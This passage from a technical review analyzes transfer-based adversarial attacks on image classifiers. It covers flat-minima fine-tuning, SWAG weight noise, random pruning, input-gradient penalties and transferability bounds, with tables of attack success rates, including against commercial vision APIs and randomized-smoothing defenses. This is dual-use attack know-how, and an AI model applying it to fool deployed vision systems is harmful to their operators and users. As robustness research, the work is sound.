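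The ball used in fine-tuning is much smaller than the typical noise in the attack. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues fine-tuned with a ball of radius λ = 1, then attacked the fine-tuned surrogate with noise of σ = 0.009. Noise of that size moves a ResNet-50's weights a distance of about 45, so the ball contains practically none of the networks that the attack draws. A small ball may still be a sensible choice, because moving along the gradient raises the loss much faster than moving in a random direction. But λ is a separate training setting, and the derivation does not determine its value.

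### How the update differs from SAM

With γ = 1, the update would be ∇L(w + e*), which is exactly SAM's update with radius λ. Li and colleagues computed the second gradient much closer to w and extrapolated. On ImageNet, their settings give

10 · ∇L(w + 0.1e*) − 9 · ∇L(w)

On a quadratic loss, this equals SAM's update with a radius of 1, more than three times the radius of 0.3 used in large-ρ SAM. On other losses, the two updates differ. For example, when L = w⁴/4 and w = 1, the ordinary gradient is 1. SAM uses a gradient of 1.33 with a radius of 0.1 and 8 with a radius of 1, while the extrapolated gradient is 10 · 1.331 − 9 = 4.31.

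The update by Li and colleagues therefore responds strongly to curvature close to the weights, but it can miss a steep rise in loss further out that SAM with a large radius would detect. Both updates need two gradients per training step, but Gubri and colleagues trained their SAM surrogates from scratch, while Li and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network for only ten epochs.

### Gains from fine-tuning

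The table shows CIFAR-10 success rates (%) at 4/255 for each stage of the method. The averages cover the six architectures other than ResNet-18, and PyramidNet is the hardest of them to attack.

| Surrogate | One-step attack, average | I-FGSM, average | I-FGSM, PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 30.51 | 43.06 | 12.70 |
| With Gaussian noise | 36.22 | 57.36 | 19.61 |
| Fine-tuned, with Gaussian noise | 47.00 | 78.98 | 41.50 |
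| Fine-tuned, with SWAG noise | 50.74 | 83.38 | 48.93 |

Fine-tuning increases transfer success more than the noise does, and higher accuracy can hardly explain the gain. At σ = 0.009, the network at the center of the Gaussian had a test accuracy of 91.68%, and the least accurate of 100 sampled networks had 90.59%. Fine-tuning raised these to 92.65% and 91.91%. The average I-FGSM success rate rose by more than 21 points, while accuracy rose by only about one point.

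The gap between the center and the worst sample shrank from 1.09 to 0.74 points, which suggests that the region around the center became somewhat flatter. This evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues did not measure the Hessian. They used a σ of 0.009 after fine-tuning, less than the 0.012 that worked best before it. If a flatter region helped mainly by letting the attacker add more noise, the best σ should have increased.

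### SWAG as a source of noise

The last row of the table uses noise learned from training instead of equal noise. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG to make classifiers' uncertainty estimates more reliable. SWAG runs SGD at a constant learning rate from a trained network, saves checkpoints, and fits a Gaussian to them. Its mean is the SWA average, and its covariance has two parts, each halved because both include the variance of the weights.

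The diagonal part records how much each weight varied on its own. A weight that took the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 gets a standard deviation of 0.16, while one that took the values 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 gets 0.008. The low-rank part records how weights varied together. It uses a matrix D whose K columns are the deviations of the last K checkpoints from the running average. A sample is then

w_SWA + (1/√2) · s ⊙ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) · D z₂

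where s lists the standard deviations of the weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian noise. As with SWA, batch normalization needs new statistics, here for each sample, which Maddox and colleagues computed on a tenth of the ImageNet training data.

In tests on CIFAR-100, they found that the full SWAG Gaussian matched the width of the posterior well along the directions in which the checkpoints varied most, while the diagonal version had almost no variance there. They also expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions, because the checkpoints explore only a small subspace. Li and colleagues partly compensated for this by adding a little noise, equal in all directions (σ = 0.002), to the SWAG covariance.

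The low-rank part of the SWAG covariance made little difference to the attack, so Li and colleagues used only the diagonal. This counts against the Bayesian account, since an approximation that misses the main directions of the posterior worked about as well as one that captures them. It also supports the more modest explanation for why LGV deviations still helped on a different network, since diagonal SWAG noise worked very well with the right size for each weight but no information about which weights move together.

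The gain from 78.98% to 83.38% can't be credited to the covariance alone. Fine-tuning with SWAG used a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.001, and on CIFAR-10 λ was 0.2 instead of 2. SWAG also centered the Gaussian on an average of checkpoints, and in the LGV experiments, weight averaging after a high learning rate greatly improved transfer.

### Comparison with LGV and cSGLD

LGV is the most similar competing method because it also trains for ten extra epochs at a learning rate of 0.05. The table compares ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Success rates are percentages, and the average covers ten convolutional targets.

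| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | SENet-154 | Inception v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 39.22 | 35.58 | 17.66 | 15.60 | 27.69 |
| LGV | 89.02 | 88.20 | 54.82 | 45.76 | 72.28 |
| Fine-tuned, with SWAG noise | 97.79 | 98.02 | 85.41 | 73.12 | 91.33 |

The lead over LGV was largest on targets that are hard for LGV. On Inception v3, fine-tuning with equal noise reached only 51.02%, so most of the lead there came from SWAG and the settings used with it. On CIFAR-10, the lead was smaller (83.38% against 79.17%), and fine-tuning with equal noise only matched LGV.

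Li and colleagues also compared their method with cSGLD at 4/255. Their method reached 80.32% on DenseNet-121 and 61.15% on EfficientNet-B0, compared with 61.49% and 31.11% for cSGLD. They attribute part of the difference to being able to draw new networks indefinitely, whereas cSGLD produces a fixed set. In line with this, transfer improved as they sampled more networks. However, they took the cSGLD results from Gubri and colleagues' paper, and the two methods differ in training as well as sampling.

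Varying one network well can improve transfer more than using several architectures. Attacks from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 92.21% on seven targets, compared with 57.52% for SVRE, an ensemble attack, on four ordinary networks with different architectures. Vision transformers remained hard to fool. The success rate on a standard one, ViT-B, was only 21.66%, about twice LGV's. Results on adversarially trained targets varied widely. The method fooled a robust EfficientNet 67.05% of the time but a robust ResNet-50 only 11.02% of the time, barely more than an ordinary surrogate's 9.26%.

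### Adding noise to the images

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) followed up with *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, which adds random noise to the image as well as to the weights. They reason that different networks may preprocess the same image differently, so an attack should also work for slightly different inputs. At each step, their attack pairs each of five sets of weights with each of five noisy images and averages the 25 gradients.

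Image noise can also have different variances in different directions. SWAG can fit a distribution to the perturbations from successive attack steps, just as it fits one to the weights from successive checkpoints. This takes no training, because the attack already produces the perturbations.

Their ImageNet targets were five convolutional networks, four transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The table gives success rates (%) at 8/255 for a ResNet-50 surrogate.

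| Surrogate | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | BEiT-B | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.52 | 24.06 | 6.50 | 7.24 | 20.47 |
| LGV, five networks per step | 90.80 | 61.86 | 14.20 | 18.08 | 45.20 |
| Equal noise on weights and images, no fine-tuning | 82.86 | 60.96 | 18.52 | 23.46 | 45.09 |
| The same with learned image noise | 92.40 | 77.22 | 29.20 | 36.74 | 56.39 |
| Earlier weight-only method, fine-tuned | 97.10 | 84.34 | 24.04 | 33.60 | 56.06 |
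| Joint method, fine-tuned | 99.12 | 95.64 | 58.20 | 73.98 | 75.20 |

Without any training, adding noise to both weights and images matched LGV, and learned image noise matched the earlier fine-tuned method. But the joint attack uses five times as many gradients per step as LGV, and more samples improve its results. Image noise can also help without weight noise. In the benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, averaging the gradient over points near the image raised the success rate of a momentum attack on a vision transformer from 14.5% to 31.9%, at a budget of 16/255.

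The joint fine-tuning looks for the worst shift of the weights and the worst shift of each training image. With λₑ as the radius for images, the same linear approximation gives

average over training images of L + λ‖∇_w L‖ + λₑ‖∇ₓ L‖

where the weight gradient is that of the average loss and the image gradient is specific to each image. The second penalty flattens the loss in input space. Li and colleagues varied both radii and retuned the other settings each time, which shows how much each penalty contributes. The table gives average success rates (%) on the ten targets.

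| Weight radius λ | λₑ = 0 | λₑ = 0.5 | λₑ = 1 | λₑ = 5 | λₑ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.66 | 71.22 | 74.33 | 66.00 | 47.43 |
| 0.5 | 54.24 | 73.78 | 75.60 | 67.51 | 49.09 |
| 1 | 55.58 | 72.81 | 75.20 | 65.84 | no convergence |
| 2 | 51.67 | 66.02 | 70.78 | no convergence | no convergence |

The weight penalty alone adds at most 8 points, while the image penalty alone adds almost 27. Once the image penalty is at its best value, the weight penalty adds only 1.3 points. On these targets, flattening the loss in input space therefore matters much more than flattening it further in weight space. Every surrogate in the grid uses SWAG, so its averaged center probably already lies in a flat region of weight space even when λ is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning with SWAG reached 47.66%, compared with 20.47% for the ordinary network.

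The image penalty resembles adversarial training, as Li and colleagues point out. Like slight adversarial training in Gubri and colleagues' experiments, it helped most against transformers. On CIFAR-10, where none of the targets is a transformer, the joint method improved on the weight-only method by only about two points (85.52% compared with 83.44%).

A larger image radius works better against adversarially trained targets. With no weight penalty, raising λₑ from 1 to 10 increased the average success rate on five such targets from 14.11% to 22.72%, but lowered it from 74.33% to 47.43% on ordinary targets. The joint method also raised the success rate from 26.76% to 85.04% on a ResNet-50 protected by randomized smoothing. This defense classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies, so a surrogate that also works with noisy copies is well suited to attacking it.

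### Pruning weights at random

*RaPA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets a random selection of the surrogate's weights to zero at each attack step. The researchers studied targeted attacks, which are harder to transfer, and suspected that the perturbations depended on a small number of weights.

To check this, they deleted the 0.5% of weights in a ResNet-50 that mattered most for each adversarial image. For seven existing attacks, the success rate on this surrogate fell from about 98% to between 16.0% and 51.3%. Deleting the 0.5% that mattered least changed almost nothing. Perturbations from the pruning attack depended less on a few weights and succeeded 64.5% of the time after the most important ones were deleted.

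If each weight θᵢ has a probability p of being zero, Su and colleagues approximate the expected loss as

L + ½p(1 − p) · Σ Hᵢᵢθᵢ²

Gaussian noise with the same variance on every weight gives ½σ² · Σ Hᵢᵢ instead, so pruning acts like noise proportional to each weight's size. At p = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.11 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.002 for a weight of 0.01. The pruning formula omits that pruning also shrinks each weight on average. This effect is also proportional to p, so it does not become negligible relative to the noise when p is small.

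With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, random pruning reached an average targeted success rate of 45.0% on six transformer-based models, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier attack in the comparison. As with Gaussian noise, the success rate depended on the amount, and on a wider set of 16 targets it peaked at 72.4% with p = 0.05. Removing the most important 1% of weights instead ruined the surrogate, and the success rate was 0.2%.

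Nearly all the benefit came from the normalization layers, which contain well under 1% of a ResNet-50's weights. Pruning only those layers gave 72.1%, while pruning only the final linear layer gave 41.1%. Setting a normalization layer's scale to zero blocks the signal from a whole filter, much like the filter zeroing Zhang, Cho and colleagues used to test their account of very non-robust features. Random pruning may therefore help by preventing the attack from relying on any one filter, without having to identify the harmful ones.

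Pruning also improved a surrogate that already had sharpness-aware training, from 42.2% to 51.6% in the same transfer to transformer-based models. It brought no clear gain in untargeted attacks at this large budget, because an existing method already succeeded 98.2% of the time. Su and colleagues did not compare pruning with Gaussian weight noise, so it is unclear whether scaling the noise to the weights improves transfer. Testing both on the same surrogate, in untargeted attacks with a small budget, would help settle this.

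## Smoothness and gradient similarity as a rival explanation

Li and colleagues improved transfer by penalizing image gradients, which suggests that the cause of transfer may lie in input space, where the attack takes place. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains transfer by how smooth the surrogate's loss is around an image and how well the surrogate's input gradients agree with the target's. In this account, a flat minimum is useful only if it improves smoothness or gradient agreement.

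In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon attacked ImageNet classifiers using ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained with different L2 perturbation budgets. For targeted attacks on convolutional networks, the best training budget was about 0.1. Against a VGG16, at an attack budget of 16/255, the success rate was 40.0% with an ordinary surrogate, 78.8% with one trained at 0.1 and 62.4% with one trained at 1. They suggest that very robust surrogates ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* starts from this rise and fall in success and offers a different explanation for it.

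### Two quantities and a bound

The paper measures smoothness by the dominant eigenvalue σ (the largest in absolute value) of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over images. A smaller σ means a smoother surrogate. If the gradient has length 1 and the attack moves the image a distance of 0.2, the gradient changes by at most about 0.2σ. With σ = 0.5, the change is at most about 0.1, which turns the gradient by less than 6°. With σ = 5, the change can be large enough to cancel the gradient. The attack's initial direction therefore stays valid for longer on a smooth surrogate.

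Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients at the same image. The paper counts a transfer as successful if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. The steps of its proof combine into a lower bound on the probability of success:

Pr(success) ≥ 1 − α − γ_F − γ_G − [ ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(c_F − ε√(2 − 2S)) ] / (ε − c_G)

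Here F is the surrogate, G is the target, and ε is the largest L2 length of the perturbation. The attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most α, and γ_F and γ_G are the models' ordinary error rates. S is the lowest gradient similarity on any image. The term c_F grows as the surrogate becomes smoother, and c_G depends on the target.

The attacker can't change γ_G or c_G, but can lower α with a stronger attack and γ_F with a more accurate surrogate. The attacker can also control smoothness and measure it without the target. Similarity is the hardest term to influence deliberately because it depends on the target network, which the attacker can't see.

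The bound shows the direction of each term's effect, but it guarantees nothing for the networks in the paper. Suppose the attack always fools the surrogate, both models are perfectly accurate, and c_G, which the researchers expect to be small, is zero. The bound then reduces to c_F/ε − √(2 − 2S). Because c_F can't exceed ε in this case, the bound is positive only if S is above 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG16 was 0.141, and the best surrogate reached only 0.219, so the case for smoothness and gradient similarity rests on the experiments.

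### Why mild adversarial training helps

The researchers trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 1. They also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with budgets from 0.05 to 5. The curvature σ fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined gradually over the whole range. A little adversarial training therefore makes a surrogate much smoother and only slightly reduces similarity, but more of it keeps reducing similarity with hardly any further gain in smoothness. The best training budget depended on both the dataset and the attack budget.

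The paper also derives the gain in smoothness. It assumes that each training image is at a local minimum of the loss in input space, where the worst rise within a distance ε is about ½σε², so resisting perturbations means reducing σ. The assumption is doubtful because it requires the gradient to be zero at every training image. At an ordinary image, a small perturbation raises the loss mainly through the gradient, by up to ε times the gradient's length, so mild adversarial training mostly penalizes long gradients.

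The measured σ depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 makes the gradient and the curvature ten times smaller but doesn't change the I-FGSM perturbation. The c_F in the bound doesn't have this problem, because it divides by the gradient's length. A method that shortens gradients could therefore make a surrogate look smoother than it is from the attacker's point of view. LIGS, which Benz and colleagues used, would be a useful check because it compares only gradient directions.

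### Does a shift in the data reduce similarity?

The researchers explain the loss of similarity through the training data. They assume that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Adversarial training adds images that may lie off this manifold, and a larger perturbation budget allows more of them. The surrogate then learns from a different distribution than the target model, so their gradients should agree less.

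Data augmentation also shifts the distribution, so the researchers used it to test this idea. Cutout masks part of an image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Label smoothing moves some of the label's probability to the wrong classes. All four reduced the cosine similarity between a ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. It fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, and to between 0.035 and 0.047 with the other three, which all alter labels.

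Transfer also declined. The strongest Mixup setting raised the surrogate's accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1% but lowered its success rate against the VGG16 at 4/255 from 42.3% to 15.5%. Training recipes designed for accuracy can therefore produce worse surrogates for an attacker.

Other results in the paper suggest that a mismatch in the data can't be the whole reason. If it were, training both networks with the same augmentation should restore the similarity. It did for Mixup, where the cosine was 0.160, but the cosine was only 0.064 for two CutMix networks and 0.022 for two label-smoothed ones. CutMix and label smoothing seem to make the gradients of separately trained networks less alike even when the networks learn from the same distribution.

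Mixup also shows that gradient similarity at the original image isn't enough to explain transfer. Attacks from a Mixup surrogate fooled a Mixup-trained VGG16 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for an ordinary surrogate, even though the ordinary surrogate's gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.038 with the target's. Smoothness could explain this result, since Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

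### Gradient penalties and SAM

The researchers then looked for methods that improve smoothness without altering the data. They compared SAM with three penalties added to the training loss. The first penalizes the length of the loss's input gradient. The second penalizes the size of the input Jacobian, which holds the gradients of all the class scores. The third penalizes the gradient with respect to the weights. They limited each method's strength so that accuracy stayed above 90%.

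The table gives success rates (%) for untargeted PGD attacks. The first three numeric columns use a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG16 target on CIFAR-10. The last uses a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNette and is averaged over the targets VGG16, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and Xception.

| Surrogate training | Gradient cosine | VGG16, 4/255 | VGG16, 8/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 27.1 |
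| Mild adversarial training | 0.139 | 50.3 | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 | 67.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 | 69.8 |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 52.5 | 87.1 | 31.4 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 52.1 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.2 | 95.5 | 78.1 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 | 77.3 |

The clearest evidence for smoothness comes from the input-gradient penalty, which left gradient cosine similarity almost unchanged but raised the success rate against the VGG16 by 13 points at 4/255 and 22 points at 8/255. Both input-space penalties reduced σ much more than SAM or the weight-gradient penalty did, especially on CIFAR-10, while SAM did better on gradient similarity.

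The paper therefore recommends combining SAM with one of the input-space penalties. On CIFAR-10, SAM with the Jacobian penalty was the best combination, but adding the input-gradient penalty to SAM made it worse at 4/255, where the cosine fell from 0.196 to 0.153. On ImageNette, both combinations were far better than SAM alone.

The researchers also sent their ImageNette perturbations to three commercial image-recognition services. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, attacks from a surrogate trained with both SAM and the input-gradient penalty succeeded on 93.4% of images at Alibaba Cloud, 63.8% at Baidu and 28.4% at Amazon's Rekognition. Attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 52.2%, 53.8% and 13.4%. The input-gradient penalty alone did better than SAM alone on all three services, so smoothness may matter more when the target is very different from the surrogate.

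### How well the two quantities predict transfer

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between gradient similarity and success rate was 0.86 to 0.92 at 4/255, depending on the target, but only 0.59 to 0.82 at 16/255. The correlation between smoothness and success rate rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. This would be expected if similarity determines how good the starting direction is and smoothness determines how far it remains useful. Together, similarity and smoothness explained 77% to 92% of the variance in success rates on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. The surrogate's accuracy was a poor predictor of success rate.

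Augmented surrogates can inflate such correlations because they have very low similarity and transfer poorly. Among the eight surrogates in the table, none of which uses these augmentations, the correlation between the cosine and success against the VGG16 is 0.88 at 4/255 and 0.57 at 8/255. The paper's figures for this target are 0.92 and 0.88. At the larger budget, similarity is a much weaker guide to choosing between good surrogates.

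### What SAM changes

SAM might help transfer because it finds flat minima, because its gradients resemble those of other networks, or because it smooths the loss in input space. Smoothness can't be the main reason on CIFAR-10, where SAM beat the input-gradient penalty, which smooths the loss more, and the Jacobian penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons each. On ImageNette, however, the Jacobian penalty beat SAM every time, consistent with Li and colleagues' results on ImageNet.

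There is more direct evidence for similarity. When all the networks had the same architecture, SAM surrogates had gradients more similar than ordinary surrogates' to those of networks trained by every other method. No other single method had this advantage in every case. The researchers argue that such results extend to other architectures because angles obey the triangle inequality, but the inequality gives only loose bounds when the angles are large. If a SAM surrogate's gradient is 60° from an ordinary ResNet-18's, and the ResNet-18's is 82° from a VGG16's (a cosine of 0.141), the SAM surrogate's could be anywhere between 22° and 142° from the VGG16's. The measured increase in cosine from 0.141 to 0.196 is therefore better evidence.

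Gradient similarity also comes close to describing transfer itself, since the attack can only follow the surrogate's gradient. Finding that SAM increases similarity shows what has changed in the function, but not why training against nearby weights changes it in this way. Flatness could be the reason, in which case the two accounts would describe different steps of the same process.

The paper doesn't measure sharpness in weight space, so its results can't show whether flatness improves transfer. Its experiment with a weight-gradient penalty comes closest to a test. SAM roughly penalizes the length of the weight gradient, and this penalty uses the squared length, so both should favor flat regions. But on ImageNette, SAM raised the average success rate by 25 points and the penalty raised it by only 4. Either flatness doesn't explain SAM's gain, or the penalty flattened the surrogate less than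 SAM did. The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 92.8%, while SAM raised it to 95.2%. Hessian measurements on the same surrogates would show which explanation is right.

An experiment with LGV bears on whether SAM's advantage depends on the basin it reaches. The researchers continued training SAM surrogates at a high learning rate and attacked the collected checkpoints. Success against a ResNet-50 at 4/255 fell from 76.8% to 70.8% with ordinary SGD updates but rose to 81.5% with SAM updates. They infer that SGD had moved the surrogates out of the favorable basin. But an ordinary network that continued with SAM updates reached 79.5%, so the starting basin seems to matter less than the updates used afterward.

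The researchers speculate that SAM succeeds for a Bayesian reason. They cite a theoretical result that SAM can be seen as a relaxation of Bayesian learning, and suggest that a SAM network acts like the average of many networks. Attacking it would then be a little like attacking an ensemble, which would explain why its gradients are similar to those of so many other networks. This resembles the averaged LGV model, whose gradient approximates an average over checkpoints. The researchers leave the exact reason for SAM's success open.

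SAM is also associated with better transfer from vision transformers. Attacks at 16/255 on six convolutional classifiers had an average success rate of 38.9% from the standard public version of ViT-B/16 and 60.6% from the public SAM version, although the SAM version was less accurate (80.2% versus 84.5%). The standard version was also pretrained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with Mixup and other augmentations, and these differences may account for part of the gain.

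### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirm that attacks from robust surrogates can transfer very well, but few measure smoothness or gradient similarity. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) attacked eight ImageNet architectures from four smaller ones at 16/255, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. Attacks from ordinary surrogates left ordinary targets with 32.9% accuracy and adversarially trained targets with 48.1%. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates left ordinary targets with 26.6% and adversarially trained targets with 13.2%. Adversarially trained surrogates therefore had a much larger advantage against targets trained the same way. This fits the distribution-shift argument, though Awad and colleagues attribute it to shared robust features.

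Whether robustness helps also depends on the dataset. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reports that attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate had an average success rate of 76.0% against four ordinary ImageNet classifiers at 16/255, compared with 44.0% for attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ordinary surrogate did better, with 83.9% for a ResNet-18 and 29.1% for a robust surrogate. When Jiang and Chen varied only the training budget, they found the same peak at mild robustness.

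Jiang and Chen's main result supports the role of smoothness. Many attacks randomly resize and pad the image at every step, which averages the gradient over slightly different inputs. On ImageNet, resizing and padding raised the ordinary surrogate's success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the robust surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%. They found that resizing moves both surrogates' gradients away from their original direction, but reduces noise only if the gradient was noisy to begin with. They present this only as a possible explanation.

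If SAM worked mainly by smoothing the input loss, one might expect resizing to hurt SAM surrogates too. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adding resizing to a momentum attack from a SAM surrogate changed the average success rate on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 from 81.0% to 83.3%. This difference is within the spread between training runs, but it is not the large drop seen with robust surrogates. The result also suggests that SAM works differently from adversarial training.

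*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a surrogate's robustness doesn't predict transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and found correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance. A trade-off in which transfer peaks at intermediate robustness would also produce a weak linear correlation, so this result doesn't count against the smoothness and gradient similarity explanation.

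*FlyHack* (2026) measured both gradient cosines and transfer, though mostly on simulations of the fly's visual system. The average cosine was 0.14 between the fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. With the same perturbation size for every source, attacks succeeded more often between fly models (61%) than between convolutional networks (50%). With the perturbation size adapted to each source, attacks succeeded less often between fly models (15% versus 29%). The figures for the convolutional networks come from only 24 outcomes, but the reversal is a reason to compare similarity and transfer at several perturbation sizes.

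## Whether flatness itself causes the gain

Training for flat minima produces good surrogates, but it also changes their input gradients and perhaps the features they use. Flatness could therefore cause the better transfer or just be a side effect of the training. Theory helps little here, partly because most of it concerns flatness in input space. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) present attacks that search for adversarial images in flat regions of the surrogate's loss. Both report better transfer but acknowledge that theory does not yet explain why flatness should help.

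### A bound on the transfer gap

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, tried to supply that theory and concluded that flatter adversarial images do not necessarily transfer better. Let L(x) be the surrogate's loss at an image x, and let D(x) be the target's loss minus L(x). For a small perturbation δ, they bound the average squared gap at the adversarial image:

E[ D(x + δ)² ] ≤ E[ D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖² ] + (1 + C) · E[ ‖δ‖²‖∇L(x + δ)‖² ] + 2 · E[ ‖δ‖² Σ |Hᵢᵢ(x + δ)| ]

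All derivatives are with respect to the image, and Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the surrogate's loss with respect to colour value i. The first term measures how much the two networks differ on the original image, in both loss and input gradient. The second contains the squared length of the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial image, which is what Fan and colleagues mean by flatness. The third measures how fast that gradient changes nearby.

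They argue that an attack can shorten the gradient while leaving the third term large. They illustrate this with sin(x²). Its peaks at x = 1.25 and x = 2.80 both have a height of 1 and a gradient of zero, but the curvature is 6.3 at the first and 31.4 at the second.

Under the Hessian-based definitions, the second peak is sharper. So the bound implies that a small gradient at one point is not enough, but it gives no reason to doubt that low curvature helps. An upper bound also cannot show that a particular image will transfer badly, because the actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

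The bound relies on five assumptions. The probability density of natural images is at most B₁, and its gradient has length at most B₂. Adversarial images are no more probable than the originals, and their loss is at least as high on the surrogate as on the target. The surrogate resembles a ResNet, with linear layers followed by ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The constant C is B₁/(B₁ + B₂‖δ‖), which is at most 1.

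This value of C conflicts with the third assumption. The proof requires C to be at least the ratio of the original image's density to the adversarial image's, which is at least 1 if adversarial images are less probable. If the originals were ten times as probable, C would have to be at least 10, so the gradient term's weight, 1 + C, would be at least 11, while the curvature term's weight would stay at 2. Repairing the proof would therefore make flatness, as Fan and colleagues define it, more important.

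The curvature term also misses much of a ReLU network's curvature. Such a network consists of many linear pieces, and within each piece the cross-entropy loss can only curve upward, so any sharp peak must lie where pieces meet. Second derivatives at a single point do not capture these kinks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) estimates curvature from how the gradient changes over a short distance, which can span several pieces. It finds that the trace of the Hessian is consistently negative near loss peaks. An attack that penalizes this negative curvature reached flatter peaks than two earlier flatness-based attacks, PGN and RAP.

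### Experiments with flat regions

Fan and colleagues also built an attack, TPA, from their bound. It raises the surrogate's loss while penalizing the length of the gradient at ten random points around the adversarial image. This favors flat regions, whereas a penalty at the image alone would favor only flat points. They tested TPA on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates (%) for a ResNet-50 surrogate. ViT and Swin are transformers.

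| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | VGG19 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.9 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 43.1 | 55.9 |
| RAP (seeks flat regions) | 95.0 | 93.8 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates image blocks) | 97.0 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TPA | 99.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

TPA also had the highest success rate in targeted attacks, with 31.9% on DenseNet-121 compared with 18.6% for RAP. In a small test, a volunteer judged GPT-4's and Claude 3's descriptions of 100 adversarial images. GPT-4's descriptions were at least slightly wrong for 56 images and Claude 3's for 62.

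These results support a role for flatness in input space more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Sampling points from a wider area mostly improved transfer, which fits the view that flatness must extend over a region. Increasing the weight of the penalty helped at first and then hurt, because the attack then gave too little weight to the loss itself. BSR beat RAP on the transformers, so an attack can transfer well without optimizing for flatness.

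*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a different bound and uses it to defend flatness. The second key quantity in this bound is the discrepancy between surrogate and target, so the paper's attack looks for flat regions across a varied set of surrogates. The two bounds are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them, since both combine the shape of the surrogate's loss with a difference between surrogate and target.

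### From flat images to flat weights

These bounds and attacks concern how the loss changes with the image, whereas SAM and weight averaging are meant to find weights around which the training loss is flat. No term in Fan and colleagues' bound measures sharpness in weight space, so to apply the bound to flat minima, one would have to show that training for flat weights shrinks at least one of its terms.

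Flat weights might help mainly through the model-difference term, which TPA leaves out. Fan and colleagues treat this term as constant because an attack cannot change it once the attacker has chosen a surrogate, but training the surrogate differently can. The term includes the difference between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients, and in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, SAM made those gradients more similar on CIFAR-10.

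Fan and colleagues expect this term to be small whenever the two networks make similar predictions. But accurate networks can have very different input gradients, as the paper's ordinary CIFAR-10 networks did.

Researchers could test directly whether flatness causes the gain by training surrogates of one architecture with several SAM radii, measuring each term of the bound against the same targets, and seeing which terms change with the success rate. They would have to control for the scale of the loss, because a more confident surrogate can have a very different loss gap without producing different perturbations.

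### The rescaling problem

Such a test would also need a reliable measure of sharpness in weight space. In the toy network from the first section, all weights with w₁w₂ = 1 give the same function, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², so rescaling the weights can make the eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves the same for minima of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as long as the Hessian is not zero. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum does not solve the problem, because that volume is infinite for every such network with nonzero weights. In the toy network, the region extends infinitely along the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

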